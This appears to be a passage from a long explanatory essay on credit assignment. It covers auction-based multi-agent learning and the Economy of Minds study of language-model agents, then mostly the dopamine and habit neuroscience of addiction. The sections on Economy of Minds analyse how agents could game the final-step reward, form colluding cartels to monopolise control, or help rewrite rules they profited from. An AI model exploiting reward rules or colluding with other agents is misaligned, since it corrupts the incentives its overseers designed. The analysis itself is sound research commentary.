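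The second-price rule also brought back the loophole that Baum had closed. Suppose the top two bids are 100 and 6. The winner pays 6, but the previous winner receives the full winning bid of 100, including 94 that nobody paid. Since the winner can raise its bid without paying more, earlier agents can come to value worthless states highly. Chang and colleagues call this a market bubble.

They fixed this by giving every agent at least one clone with the same operation. Clones have equal values, so if they bid honestly, the top two bids are equal, and the winner pays exactly what the previous winner receives. Their main theorem is that honest bidding in this cloned system is a Nash equilibrium and conserves credit.

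The auction can also have bad equilibria. In one example from Chang and colleagues, control is worth 1 to the first agent and 2 to the second, but they bid 100 and 0. The first wins and pays nothing. The second would have to pay 100 to win something worth 2, so neither has a reason to change its bid, and the worse agent stays in control. Adding clones that also bid 0 would not by itself remove this equilibrium. Chang and colleagues argue that clones help by creating competitive pressure during learning, because a clone that tries a higher bid raises the amount an overbidding winner has to pay.

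### What happened when the bidders learned

Each agent in these experiments had a neural network that took the current state and produced a range of possible bids. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the network to increase the agent's own profit.

In the simplest test, four operations gave rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Bidders in the cloned Vickrey system learned to bid closer to these values than bidders in a Vickrey auction without clones or an auction where winners paid their own bids. The cloned system also made the best choices of operation.

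A second test put the system at one end of a chain of states, with a reward of 0.8 at the other end and 20 steps to get there. Without clones, the system failed to learn the best route, and clones were not always enough. Learned bids were random draws, so two clones seldom bid the same amount, and under the plain Vickrey payments the gap between their bids still created money. Bubbles formed in which the agent for moving left, away from the reward, outbid the agent for moving right. Another version made conservation of money a fixed rule. It paid the previous winner the second-highest bid, which was exactly what the current winner paid. With clones, this version came closest to honest bidding and learned fastest.

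This is direct evidence that the details of the payment rule matter when learned parts can adjust their bids. In theory, clones would conserve credit, but the learners did not settle exactly at the predicted equilibrium, and hardwiring credit conservation worked better than relying on the learners to produce it.

Chang and colleagues also tried harder tasks. In one, the system learned to pick sequences of rotations and shifts that made distorted images of digits readable to a fixed classifier, and scored an average of 0.933 out of 1. In another, it adapted to a changed goal faster than a single network choosing among the same skills. In all these tests the operations were fixed or trained beforehand, so an agent could learn when and how much to bid, but not how to sabotage a rival or produce a state that merely looked valuable.

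### Economy of Minds

*Economy of Minds* (Qi, Su and colleagues, 2026) applied Baum's scheme to agents built from language models. All the agents in a population share one model with fixed weights and differ in their prompts. One prompt determines when an agent is eligible to act, and another specifies what it does. The eligible agent with the highest bid wins, pays the previous winner, and acts. The last agent to act receives the reward for the finished task.

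Agents also pay a periodic rent, and the system removes those that go bankrupt. It creates new ones by mutating the prompt of the richest agent or by correcting the prompt of a failed one. *Building an Economy of AI Minds* (John, 2026) reports populations of 10 to 17 agents.

Most of the agents were deliberately limited, for example to short answers or to a single tool. Qi and colleagues compared each population with other systems on five tasks:

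| Task | Economy of Minds | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B | 57.0% in the best run, 43.9% on average | 51.9% for one unrestricted agent |
| Financial research | 60.0% | 50.0% for agents that debate |
| Scientific research | 20.0% in the best run, 8.5% on average | 5.0% best and 1.8% average for another self-improving system |
| Chip design (energy × delay, lower is better) | 39.3 | 43.1 for one unrestricted agent |
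| Data-transfer cost (lower is better) | 657 in the best run, 673 on average | 930 for an evolutionary coding system |

The mathematics result is weaker than the headline figure of 57% suggests, because the average run did worse than the single agent. The auction's contribution is also hard to isolate. On the 20-question financial research test, removing the auction lowered average accuracy from 52.5% to 48.0%, a difference of less than one question. Removing the step that creates corrected agents lowered it to 26.0%, so replacing bad agents seems to have mattered much more than auctioning control.

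These agents could not optimize their bids or inherit a parent's bid. When a new agent first became eligible, the system set its bid slightly above the highest competing bid, which guaranteed it one chance to act, and never changed the bid again. In the system that Qi and colleagues tested, an agent's judgement affected only whether it entered the auction, although John describes the agents as estimating whether they are suited to a step and bidding accordingly. Qi and colleagues also tried bids that the language models wrote themselves and bids proportional to wealth, but both worked less well. They link this to Baum's finding that adjustable bids can produce speculative bubbles.

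Prices could still change as agents came and went. If an agent bids 4 for a final step that earns 10, its profit of 6 makes it rich, and its mutated offspring bid slightly more than 4. Later generations bid higher until almost no profit remains. Qi and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, surviving bids approach the value of acting. These conditions include situations that recur indefinitely, stable rewards and a continuing chance that good new agents will enter. But their training runs were short, with 100 problems in mathematics and 30 in financial research, while Hayek3 was trained on hundreds of thousands.

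Qi and colleagues report no case in their main experiments of an agent accumulating wealth by exploiting the payments. The most obvious way to do so was through the reward for the last agent to act, since prompts could evolve and an agent might have come to enter only when a task was nearly finished. They also tested whether an agent with every tool would take over the financial-research population. Its descendants multiplied briefly around the eleventh task and then shrank back to a single agent, while specialists spread. This is some evidence against monopoly by a capable agent, but this agent was neither trying nor able to manipulate prices. Because bids were frozen, populations were small and runs were short, the absence of exploitation is little evidence of how well the rules would work against agents that could adjust their bids.

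The proofs also do not rule out collusion. An agent that consistently pays more for control than it gets back will go bankrupt. But payments inside a group cancel out, so a group of colluding agents can survive as long as it does not lose money to outsiders. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that such a cartel could become a monopoly. For example, two agents could take turns buying control from each other for 50. Neither would lose money over time, and an outsider that could do the next step better would have to pay more than 50 for a state that might be worth 10.

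Humans still write the rules of this market. Su told John that she is interested in letting agents identify which rules help or hinder collaboration and propose revisions. If the system adopted their proposals, the auction would no longer be hardwired, and agents that had profited from a loophole could help decide whether to close it.

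## Addictive drugs and the dopamine error signal

Many neuroscientists think the brain computes something very similar to a program's profit in the Hayek machine. Neurons in the midbrain release the chemical dopamine across much of the forebrain, and bursts of it seem to carry the prediction error δ. This error measures how much better or worse things went than expected, much as profit measures how far income exceeds or falls short of the price paid. Baum's programs stopped solving puzzles when they could create money. Addictive drugs may damage δ in the same way, because they raise dopamine chemically, whether or not anything has gone better than expected.

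### Why learning normally stops

The idea that dopamine carries the prediction error δ came from recordings that Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues made in animals. *Dopamine Prediction Errors in Reward Learning and Addiction* (Keiflin and Janak, 2015) reviews this work. Dopamine neurons fire a burst when food arrives unexpectedly. Once the animal has learned that a cue precedes the food, the burst moves to the cue, and the food produces little or no response. If the food doesn't come after the cue, firing drops below its usual level.

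In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognized the same pattern in temporal-difference learning, a method from computer science. The method gives each situation, or state, a value V, which is the reward the learner can expect from there on. When the learner moves from one state to the next, it computes

δ = γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(current)

where R is the reward on arrival, d is the delay and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks delayed rewards. It then adds ηδ to V(current), where η is the learning rate, until the value matches the reward and δ is zero.

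The dopamine error signal is an arbiter because it determines which actions and cues gain value. It is hardwired in that genes specify the brain circuits that compute it. The learned components are the values and habits it strengthens.

Recordings alone can't show that dopamine causes learning. In 2013, Steinberg and colleagues tested whether it does, using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that a tone predicts sugar, and a lamp then comes on together with the tone, the rat learns little about the lamp because the sugar is no longer a surprise. The researchers used laser pulses to activate rats' dopamine neurons as they drank the expected sugar. These rats did learn about the new cue, and later went looking for sugar when the cue appeared alone. Rats that received the same pulses between trials did not. So a burst of dopamine at the right moment can produce learning even when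 the reward is fully expected.

Dopamine does more than signal prediction errors. Some dopamine neurons respond to painful or merely striking events, and Keiflin and Janak say that prediction error may not account for every burst of dopamine activity.

### A term that learning cannot remove

Redish, in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, published in 2004, made one change to the equation. For a drug such as cocaine he replaced it with

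δ = max(γ^d[R + V(next)] − V(current) + D, D)

D is the surge of dopamine that the drug causes chemically. The formula still includes R because drugs are also rewarding in the ordinary way, and the user can learn to predict that reward. But δ is the larger of two numbers, one of which is D, so it can never fall below D however well the user predicts the drug.

When simulating choice, Redish set R to 1 and D to 0.025. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, there is no discounting, and nothing of value follows the drug. The first dose gives a δ of 1.025 and raises the drug's value from 0 to 0.1025, while a natural reward of 1 would raise it to 0.1. The two values stay close for some time, but after the 36th dose the drug's value is 1.002, which is more than R. The ordinary part of the error is now negative, so the formula switches to D, and every later dose adds 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.0025 to the value.

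| Times received | Value of natural reward | Value of drug | Value of drug if δ had no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 10 | 0.651 | 0.668 | 0.668 |
| 36 | 0.977 | 1.002 | 1.002 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1.162 | 1.025 |
| 500 | 1.000 | 2.162 | 1.025 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 3.412 | 1.025 |

In the last column, the drug still adds 0.025 to every error, but the error can go negative. The value then settles at 1.025, so the drug seems only 2.5% better than it is, which is too small a difference to do much harm. The runaway growth comes entirely from the floor on the error. Redish's reason for including the floor is that the drug acts on dopamine directly, so no change in expectation can cancel the surge. That claim about brains could be wrong. If a strong expectation inhibits dopamine neurons enough to offset some of the chemical effect, the last column might be closer to the truth.

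### Choice, price and Redish's own doubt

Redish's simulated agents chose between two paths, one leading to the drug and the other to an ordinary reward of varying size. Their choices depended on the relative value of the two. They chose the drug more often with more experience and less often when the alternative was larger. For example, using the numbers in the table, an agent that chooses in proportion to value and has an alternative worth 2 takes the drug 37% of the time after 100 doses, 52% after 500 and 63% after 1,000.

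This matches some of what happens with real drugs. People who can choose between cocaine and money take less cocaine as the sum rises, and treatment programmes use this by giving vouchers to patients who stay off drugs. The model implies that vouchers should work best early in addiction, before the drug's value has risen far above anything a clinic could offer.

Price has a similar effect. Redish simulated sessions in which each choice carried a cost, and scaled the results so that the number of choices at zero cost was 1. Adding 0.1 to the cost reduced choices of natural rewards by about 15% of their zero-cost number (a slope of −1.5), but choices of the drug by only 8% (a slope of −0.8). A fixed cost matters less as the value of the reward grows. In the theory of rational addiction, by the economists Becker and Murphy, users weigh present and future costs consistently, and addiction is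 their best available choice. According to Redish, that theory predicts that drug use will respond to price about as much as other consumption does, while his model predicts that it will respond less and less with use.

The model also doesn't require a change in the dopamine system for casual use to become addiction. R makes the drug attractive at first, while D adds up slowly.

Redish called it "highly unlikely" that values really grow without limit. The brain has ways of compensating for repeated surges, and he modelled one of them by multiplying every R and D by a factor that shrinks by 1% with each dose. All the values then stayed finite, and he reports that the simulations otherwise behaved much as before. In the worked example, the drug's value is about 0.91 after 100 doses, but a natural reward that used to be worth 1 is now worth about 0.37 once the agent has relearned it. The gap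 still widens because other rewards lose value while the floor prevents the drug's value from falling, which may explain why the simulations changed so little.

### Testing the model with blocking

Because δ never reaches zero for a drug, the model implies that blocking should fail. If a rat has already learned that a tone predicts cocaine, and a lamp then comes on with the tone, the lamp should still gain value.

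Panlilio, Thorndike and Schindler tested this in 2007, in *Blocking of conditioning to a cocaine-paired stimulus*. Rats gave themselves cocaine by poking their noses into a hole. One group heard a tone with each injection, and the other group had no signal. Both groups then got a tone and a light together with every injection. Finally, the rats could press a lever that turned on the light alone. The light reinforced lever-pressing in the rats that had no earlier signal, but not in those already trained with the tone. Blocking therefore occurred with cocaine, as it does with food.

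Jaffe, Pham and colleagues (2014), in *The Absence of Blocking in Nicotine High-Responders*, thought cocaine might be the wrong drug for the test. Cocaine slows the removal of dopamine that neurons have released and can make the neurons fire less, whereas nicotine makes them fire more bursts. Keiflin and Janak cite recordings in awake rats in which cocaine also increased bursts, so the contrast may be less clear. Jaffe and colleagues gave 134 rats either food or infusions of nicotine. For half of each group, a first cue predicted the reward over ten daily sessions, and for the rest the same cue appeared at unrelated times. All the rats then had four sessions with a second cue that always came with the reward, 15 times a session.

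The measure was how much of a rat's lever-pressing went to the lever that turned on the cue, so that 0.5 means no preference.

| Reward | Second cue, first cue uninformative | Second cue, first cue already predicted reward |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Nicotine | 0.55 | 0.57 |

The rats showed blocking with food but not with nicotine. Neither nicotine score differed reliably from 0.5, so the rats had learned nothing measurable about the second cue even when no other cue could block it, and there was no learning for blocking to reduce. The difference in blocking between food and nicotine was also not significant (p = 0.08).

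The case for Redish therefore rests on seven rats, the quarter that had pressed most for the first nicotine cue. Their score fell from 0.91 for the first cue to 0.74 for the second, but the drop was not statistically significant. The drop from 0.92 to 0.66 in the eight comparable food rats was significant. With only seven animals, the lack of a significant drop is weak evidence that there was no drop. Redish (2021), in *Addiction from a Computational Perspective*, nevertheless writes that most of the rats showed normal blocking for nicotine while the high responders did not, "exactly as predicted". The group figures don't support the claim about most of the rats, and testing the claim about high responders would take a larger experiment.

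A small D would also be hard to detect in this way. With the numbers in the worked example, 60 pairings would raise the second cue's value by only 0.15, while a cue trained alone would reach about 1.06, so the result would look much like blocking. The cocaine result is therefore strong evidence against a large D and weaker evidence against the D Redish used, though he predicted simply that blocking would not occur.

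### Other predictions

The model was more accurate about the timing of dopamine. Because the chemical surge never goes away in the model, an experienced user should have one burst at the cue and another at the drug. Rats trained with cocaine do show both. Aragona and colleagues found in 2009 that the response to the cue occurs in the core of the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the forebrain, and the response to the drug in the surrounding shell. Keiflin and Janak add that the rise after cocaine persists in well-trained animals and is the same size whether the rat or the experimenter gives the injection. However, cocaine produces a delayed, drawn-out increase in dopamine bursts that does not line up with any particular event, whereas δ in the model arrives on time and is credited to the state just before it.

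An experiment by Marks and colleagues in 2010 contradicted Redish's model more directly. Rats learned to press two levers for the same dose of cocaine, and then the experimenters removed one lever and lowered the dose on the other. In the model, even a smaller dose keeps adding value, only more slowly, so the rats should have come to value the remaining lever more than the one they had lost. If they had simply learned how much cocaine each lever delivered, they should have valued it less. Redish accepts that the data did not fit his model.

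His answer is that most animals that take drugs never become addicted. Only a minority of rats keep taking cocaine when the consequences become severe, and most choose a lever for saccharin over one for cocaine, though some choose the cocaine. Perhaps most animals track the dose accurately and the model applies only to the rest. This is plausible, and the variation among rats is well established independently of the theory. But it makes the model harder to refute, because any group average that contradicts it can be attributed to the animals it doesn't apply to. To test it, an experimenter would have to identify the vulnerable rats by a measure other than blocking and then look for blocking in them.

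Willuhn and colleagues found in 2014 that the dopamine response to a drug cue shrank greatly in rats whose cocaine intake escalated over many days. This fits poorly with the idea that the cue's value keeps climbing, because the cue should then release more and more dopamine. Keiflin and Janak suggest that the error signal may matter most in the early stages of drug-seeking and may not be needed to maintain it.

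### Wanting without new learning

Redish's model also does not easily explain why people take a drug while believing it is a bad choice. In the model, the drug is the highest-valued option, so there is nothing to regret. Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge propose instead that dopamine controls how strongly a cue attracts an animal at a given moment. They call this incentive salience, or "wanting", and distinguish it from "liking", the pleasure of the reward itself. In experiments they review, altering dopamine in rats changed how hard the rats worked for a reward but not the facial expressions they made when tasting something pleasant. Altering opioid signals did change the expressions. On this view, repeated drug use leaves the dopamine system oversensitive for a long time, so drug cues cause intense wanting even in someone who no longer enjoys the drug much or expects to.

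Redish thinks the two accounts are close because the value of a state that an action can reach already accounts for much of "wanting", so a drug that inflates values also inflates wanting. Zhang, Berridge and colleagues disagree in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (2009), because a learned value changes only when the animal has new experience of the reward, and wanting can change before that. In their clearest example, a rat learns that a cue comes before an unpleasantly salty taste. If the rat then becomes short of salt for the first time in its life, the cue can become attractive at once, before the rat has tasted salt in that condition.

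Zhang and colleagues model this with a factor κ for the animal's present state, which in the simplest case multiplies the learned value. If a cue has a learned value of 1 and a drug or hunger raises κ from 1 to 2, the cue immediately attracts the animal as strongly as something worth 2. In Redish's worked example, the same rise takes about 400 doses.

In Redish's account, the drug corrupts credit assignment, leaving the brain with a false record of the drug's value. In Zhang and colleagues' account, a "firewall" keeps the learned record accurate, but the drug distorts how strongly that record influences behaviour when the cue appears. The warehouse robot could fail either way, if bonuses went to the wrong policy or if an amplifier boosted one policy's confidence report. The blocking results with cocaine fit the second account more easily because that account allows normal learning about drugs.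 But the shrinking response to cues in heavy users is a problem for both. Both accounts could still be partly right. Keiflin and Janak point out that an oversensitive dopamine system could amplify the teaching signal as well as the wanting.

### Gambling and dopamine agonists in Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons. Doctors often treat it with dopamine agonists such as pramipexole and ropinirole, which stimulate dopamine receptors directly. This amounts to a natural experiment, because patients take the tablets on a schedule for tremor and stiffness, regardless of what else they are doing.

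Some Parkinson's patients who take dopamine agonists start to gamble, shop, eat or pursue sex compulsively. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson Disease* (Weintraub, Koester and colleagues, 2010) assessed 3,090 patients and found at least one such disorder in 17.1% of those taking an agonist and 6.9% of those who were not. Many patients in the second group were taking levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine. *Screening for impulse control symptoms in patients with de novo Parkinson disease* (Weintraub, Papay and Siderowf, 2013) found that 18.5% of 168 untreated patients reported some symptom, compared with 20.3% of 143 healthy people, which suggests that the disease alone doesn't raise the risk. Those percentages can't be compared with the 17.1% because they come from a short questionnaire that picks up mild symptoms. The 2010 study did not assign treatment at random, and patients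 on agonists tend to be younger. Age accounts for some of the difference between its two groups, but probably not most of it.

Mamikonyan, Siderowf and colleagues (2008), in *Long-term follow-up of impulse control disorders in Parkinson's disease*, interviewed 15 affected patients again after an average of 29 months. Twelve had stopped their dopamine agonist or cut the dose substantially. All twelve reported that the problem had eased or gone, and ten no longer met the criteria for a disorder. Most had taken more levodopa instead, so their total dopamine medication was about the same, which suggests that the agonists in particular were responsible. But the sample was tiny and had no comparison group.

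Redish's equation does not directly fit this case. D represents a burst of dopamine tied to a dose of cocaine, but an agonist acts for hours and can't single out a bet in that way. One explanation is that steady stimulation of the receptors hides the dips in dopamine that normally follow a loss. Suppose a bet wins 1 unit 45% of the time and loses 1 unit otherwise, so that it is worth −0.1 on average. If disappointments have only half their normal effect on learning, the learned value settles at about +0.24, so the bet seems worth taking even though it loses on average. Similarly, when Steinberg and colleagues activated rats' dopamine neurons at the moment an expected reward failed to arrive, the rats were slower to give up on it. In *By Carrot or by Stick*, Frank, Seeberger and O'Reilly (2004) found that Parkinson's patients learned more from good outcomes when they were on their medication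 and more from bad ones when they were off it.

Another explanation, incentive salience, is that the agonist strengthens the pull of cues such as a casino sign. The speed of patients' recovery could distinguish the two explanations, because a stronger pull should fade as soon as the drug wears off, while a false value has to be unlearned through further losses. Interviews more than two years apart are too infrequent to measure that speed.

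### Who is hijacking what

Addiction is a less clear case of hijacking than Eurisko's H59, although people often say that drugs hijack the brain's reward system. H59 was a rule that benefited from the records it falsified, whereas a drug is a molecule that corrupts the reward system without having learned to do so or benefiting from it.

The Parkinson's patients show this most clearly. A gambling habit grows because a tablet has distorted the patient's error signal, but the habit did not lead the patient to take the tablet and cannot make the distortion worse. The same is true of a rat that receives cocaine from an experimenter, and of a person's first dose of any drug, which they may take out of curiosity or because a friend offered it.

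In ordinary addiction, the first dose starts a loop. It corrupts the dopamine error signal, which then reinforces whatever came before the dose, including phoning the dealer, walking to his flat and using the lighter. These actions become more likely and lead to the next dose, which corrupts the signal again. The learned drug-seeking now exploits the arbiter, because it is reinforced for obtaining the drug that falsifies the signal. It does this without representing dopamine, much as the robot's open-aisle policy raised its confidence report without representing the rule. However, the learned part didn't find the weakness by itself. The drug's chemical action exposed it, and people then grew, refined and sold the chemicals that exploit it best.

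Hijacking also requires that the arbiter still works as built, and whether it does depends on where its boundary lies. Nicotine activates receptors that normally respond to one of the brain's own signals, so the dopamine neurons respond correctly to a false input. Cocaine acts later, on dopamine that the neurons have already released. If the arbiter is the group of neurons that computes δ, cocaine falsifies its output, but if the arbiter is the rule that strengthens whatever preceded a rise in dopamine, cocaine falsifies its input and the rule still works as built. Under either definition, long use tampers with the arbiter, because it changes the connections onto the dopamine neurons and makes the neurons easier to excite. This can happen even if the arbiter is hardwired in the sense that its own teaching signal can't change it.

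The loop also affects treatment. A doctor can lower a Parkinson's patient's dose, and the gambling cannot raise it again. A person addicted to cocaine would need the same reduction, but the behaviour that needs to weaken also controls the supply. Stopping can be hard even when the drug is prescribed. In *Dopamine Agonist Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson Disease*, Rabinak and Nirenberg (2010) followed 26 patients as they came off agonists, and five developed anxiety, panic or drug craving that levodopa did not relieve. All five had already had an impulse-control disorder.

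## Compulsive drug use and the choice between planning and habit

Researchers disagree about whether habit or planning better explains compulsion, meaning persistence in a behaviour despite punishment or serious harm. A cocaine user who has lost a job and a marriage but still phones the dealer may be acting out of habit, much as people sometimes drive to their old office after changing jobs. Or the user may have decided that nothing else available that evening would be as good. If habit has taken over from planning, the fault could lie in the mechanism that chooses between them. If the user still plans but overvalues the drug, that mechanism may be working normally, and better alternatives should reduce drug use.

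### The basal ganglia as a switch

An animal may be hungry, thirsty and frightened at once, but it cannot eat, drink and flee at the same time. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The Basal Ganglia*, propose that vertebrates evolved the basal ganglia, a group of linked structures deep in the brain, to settle such conflicts centrally. Each competing system sends a signal of its urgency, or salience. The basal ganglia let the most salient system act and block the others. Since the basal ganglia have to compare hunger with fear, the signals must be on a common scale.

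Part of the argument for a central switch is that it needs less wiring. If each of n systems had to inhibit every other one directly, the brain would need n(n − 1) connections, whereas a central switch needs only 2n. For 100 systems, that is 9,900 connections against 200. Adding one more system takes 200 new connections in the first design and two in the second. A separate switch also allows the way an animal chooses to evolve without disturbing how it walks or chews.

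Redgrave and colleagues say that relative saliences should depend partly on inherited circuits and partly on experience, so a rule such as "strongest signal wins" could be innate while the animal learns how strong many of the signals should be. They also doubt that the basal ganglia do all the selecting, because some selection probably happens throughout the brain. A drug cue could therefore win the competition in the basal ganglia by becoming very salient, or affect behaviour through some other route.

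### Planning, habit and uncertainty

When the strongest signal wins, the animal may have worked out the value of the action or simply remembered it. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Daw, Niv and Dayan describe a model with two controllers that run in parallel. The planner, which they link to the prefrontal cortex, works out step by step where each action would lead and how good the result would be. The habit system, which they link to the dorsolateral striatum, part of the basal ganglia, stores one number for each action and looks it up. Computer scientists call these model-based and model-free control. Temporal-difference learning, the method that dopamine recordings resemble, is model-free.

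Experimenters can distinguish planning from habit by changing what a reward is worth. They train a hungry rat to press a lever and then fetch food from a tray. Later they make the food unattractive, for instance by pairing it with illness, and return the rat to the lever. They deliver no food during this test, so the rat can't learn anything new about pressing. A rat that plans will press less because it foresees food it no longer wants, while a rat acting on habit will keep pressing because its stored value for the lever hasn't changed. Moderately trained rats press less after this devaluation, but rats trained extensively on a simple task don't.

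To explain the difference, Daw and colleagues suggest that for each action, the brain uses the estimate from the more certain controller. They measure uncertainty as variance, or how widely the plausible values spread. The planner learns faster because a single experience immediately updates its estimates for every earlier step, but each step of planning adds some computational error that practice does not remove. The habit system learns slowly, but recalling its stored estimates adds almost no error.

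To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose each planning step adds 0.004 to the planner's variance, and that evaluating the lever takes two steps while evaluating the tray takes one. Limited experience adds another 0.010 after moderate training and 0.004 after long training.

| | Planner's value (variance) | Habit value (variance) | In control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate training | 0.80 (0.018) | 0.60 (0.040) | Planner |
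| Lever, long training | 0.90 (0.012) | 0.85 (0.009) | Habit |
| Lever, long training, food devalued | 0.05 (0.012) | 0.85 (0.009) | Habit |
| Tray, long training, food devalued | 0.05 (0.008) | 0.85 (0.009) | Planner |

In the third row, the rat works for food to which its planner assigns almost no value. The arbiter compares only the variances, so the large difference between the two values has no effect. In the last row, the rat stops visiting the tray, which agrees with some evidence that actions close to a reward stay sensitive to its value. Simulations by Daw and colleagues also reproduced the finding that rats keep planning when they have two actions and two foods to learn about, because they then have less experience with each.

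Like the warehouse robot's confidence rule, this arbiter can make a bad choice without malfunctioning. It will choose a habit whose value is wrong but steady over a planner whose estimate is right but slightly less certain.

### The search for an arbiter in the human brain

Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2014), in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning*, used a brain scanner to look for such an arbiter. Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator* describes the task, in which people moved left or right through two stages of on-screen rooms to collect coins. In some rounds only coins of certain colours could be exchanged for money, so planning a route helped, while in others coins of any colour could be exchanged and habit was good enough. The researchers also varied how reliably a choice led to a given room.

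The model that best matched people's choices estimated each controller's reliability from its recent prediction errors and gave more control to the more reliable one. Activity in two prefrontal areas, the inferior lateral and frontopolar cortex, tracked these estimates. The connection between the arbiter areas and the posterior putamen, a region involved in habit, changed according to which controller was more reliable, but the researchers found no such change in connections to planning regions. O'Doherty suggested that habit may be the default and that the arbiter restrains it, but said this still needed testing.

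In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) scanned 22 people during a similar task and again found reliability signals in the inferior prefrontal cortex. People planned more when the second stage offered four options instead of two. But when the results of a choice were also as unpredictable as a coin toss, they fell back on habit. The arbiter therefore seems to respond to how hard planning is, as well as to how reliable each controller has been.

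Scans show only that brain activity and behaviour are correlated. More direct evidence comes from Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013), who disrupted the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and made people's choices more habitual (*Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*). But that is a different part of the prefrontal cortex, and disrupting the planner would affect choices in much the same way as disrupting an arbiter that was holding habit back. Results in rats are similarly ambiguous. Lesions of the infralimbic cortex, another prefrontal area, return heavily trained rats to planning, perhaps because they remove an arbiter that favoured habit, or perhaps because they remove part of what sustains the habit.

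This evidence does not establish that genes fix the arbitration rule. The reliability estimates change with experience, and people differ in how they form them. In *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, people with more depressive symptoms seemed to update their estimate of the habit system's reliability more sharply after reward prediction errors, and their arbitration may have depended mainly on that estimate. The evidence is consistent with either a built-in rule for comparing learned estimates or a rule that people partly learn.

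### From action to habit to compulsion

In *Neural systems of reinforcement for drug addiction* (2005), the neuroscientists Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins argue that drug use passes through stages. At first people seek a drug because they want its effects. With repetition, drug seeking becomes a habit that cues can set off, and control moves from the lower (ventral) part of the striatum to the upper (dorsal) part. In vulnerable users the prefrontal cortex also loses some of its ability to restrain the habit, which then becomes compulsive.

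Devaluation experiments support the idea that drug seeking shifts from planned action to habit. In *Habitual Alcohol Seeking*, Corbit, Nie and Janak (2012) found that devaluation made rats press less for alcohol after two weeks of pressing, but not after eight. When the researchers temporarily silenced the dorsolateral striatum in the eight-week rats, devaluation reduced their pressing again. The rats' capacity for planning had survived and could guide their behaviour once the habit was suppressed.

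Habit alone is a poor explanation of compulsion. A smoker who takes ten puffs from each of 20 cigarettes a day takes 73,000 puffs a year, so by the uncertainty rule smoking should become habitual even if nicotine did nothing unusual to the brain. But people also brush their teeth out of habit, and they would stop if the toothbrush gave them electric shocks. The theory therefore also has to explain why control doesn't return to planning when the harm becomes obvious.

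### Ten ways for a decision to go wrong

Redish proposed in 2004 that drugs add a dopamine term that learning can't cancel. *A unified framework for addiction* (Redish, Jensen and Johnson, 2008) lists overvaluation by the habit system as only one of ten vulnerabilities in how brains make decisions. A drug can disturb the body's balance, shift the level the body tries to maintain, or imitate the signals that ordinary pleasures produce. Planning can go wrong because the user overvalues the outcome or considers the wrong actions and consequences. People can misclassify their situation, as a gambler does who treats a losing streak as a special case instead of as evidence about the odds. They can also discount the future too steeply or learn at an altered rate. The remaining vulnerability, a bad balance between planning and habit, is the only one that clearly involves the arbiter.

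The framework is hard to refute because almost any case of addiction will fit at least one of its ten options. It is more useful for explaining why two people with the same diagnosis might need different treatments. For example, someone who overvalues a drug while planning might respond to information or a better offer, while someone who takes it out of habit in response to cues might do better by avoiding them.

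Two of the vulnerabilities may work against each other. An arbiter of the kind Lee and colleagues describe would rate the habit system as unreliable because of the lasting prediction errors in Redish's 2004 model, and would shift control towards planning. A drug that corrupted the habit system's values in this way could therefore reduce that system's control over behaviour instead of increasing it. This is an inference from two separate models, and the effect might be slight with the small error Redish used.

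### Cocaine, shocks and the animals that persist

The best-known evidence for compulsion in animals comes from Deroche-Gamonet, Belin and Piazza's *Evidence for Addiction-like Behavior in the Rat* (2004). They let 58 rats poke their noses into a hole for cocaine over about three months, then tested whether each rat kept trying when a signal showed cocaine was unavailable, how hard it would work for a dose, and whether it continued when doses came with a foot shock. They counted a rat as positive on a test if it scored in roughly the top third.

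Ten rats, or 17%, were positive on all three tests, and 41% were positive on none. Because the cutoff was relative, some rats had to be positive on each test however mild their behaviour was. But if the tests had been unrelated, only about two of the 58 rats (one in 27) would have been positive on all three. The excess suggests that the tests measured something in common. The ten rats had not taken more cocaine than the others, so exposure alone doesn't explain why they persisted.

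*Rescuing cocaine-induced prefrontal cortex hypoactivity prevents compulsive cocaine seeking* (Chen, Yau and colleagues, 2013) examined whether changes in the prefrontal cortex cause compulsive seeking in rats. After prolonged cocaine use, neurons in the prelimbic cortex, a prefrontal area, were harder to excite, especially in the rats that kept seeking cocaine despite shocks. Stimulating this area with light reduced these rats' seeking, while inhibiting it increased seeking under punishment. This is causal evidence that prefrontal activity restrains punished drug seeking, but it does not show that the area arbitrates between planning and habit. The area might instead help a rat foresee the shock or hold back any risky action.

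In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) gave mice a lever that sent light to their dopamine neurons and made the neurons fire, with no drug involved. All the mice learned to press it. When a press also brought a mild shock, some mice stopped and others continued. Those that continued had more excitable neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region involved in judging outcomes. Dopamine stimulation was thus enough to produce compulsive behaviour in some animals. But dopamine may not be necessary for drug reward, since mice that lack it can still come to prefer cocaine, according to Manu's (2025) review, *Rethinking computational models of addiction*.

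In a follow-up, *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction* (2018), Pascoli and colleagues found that about 60% of the mice kept pressing despite the shocks. The connections from the orbitofrontal cortex to the dorsal striatum had become stronger in these mice. When the researchers strengthened the same connections in mice that had given up, they began to press despite the shocks. Weakening the connections in persistent mice had the opposite effect.

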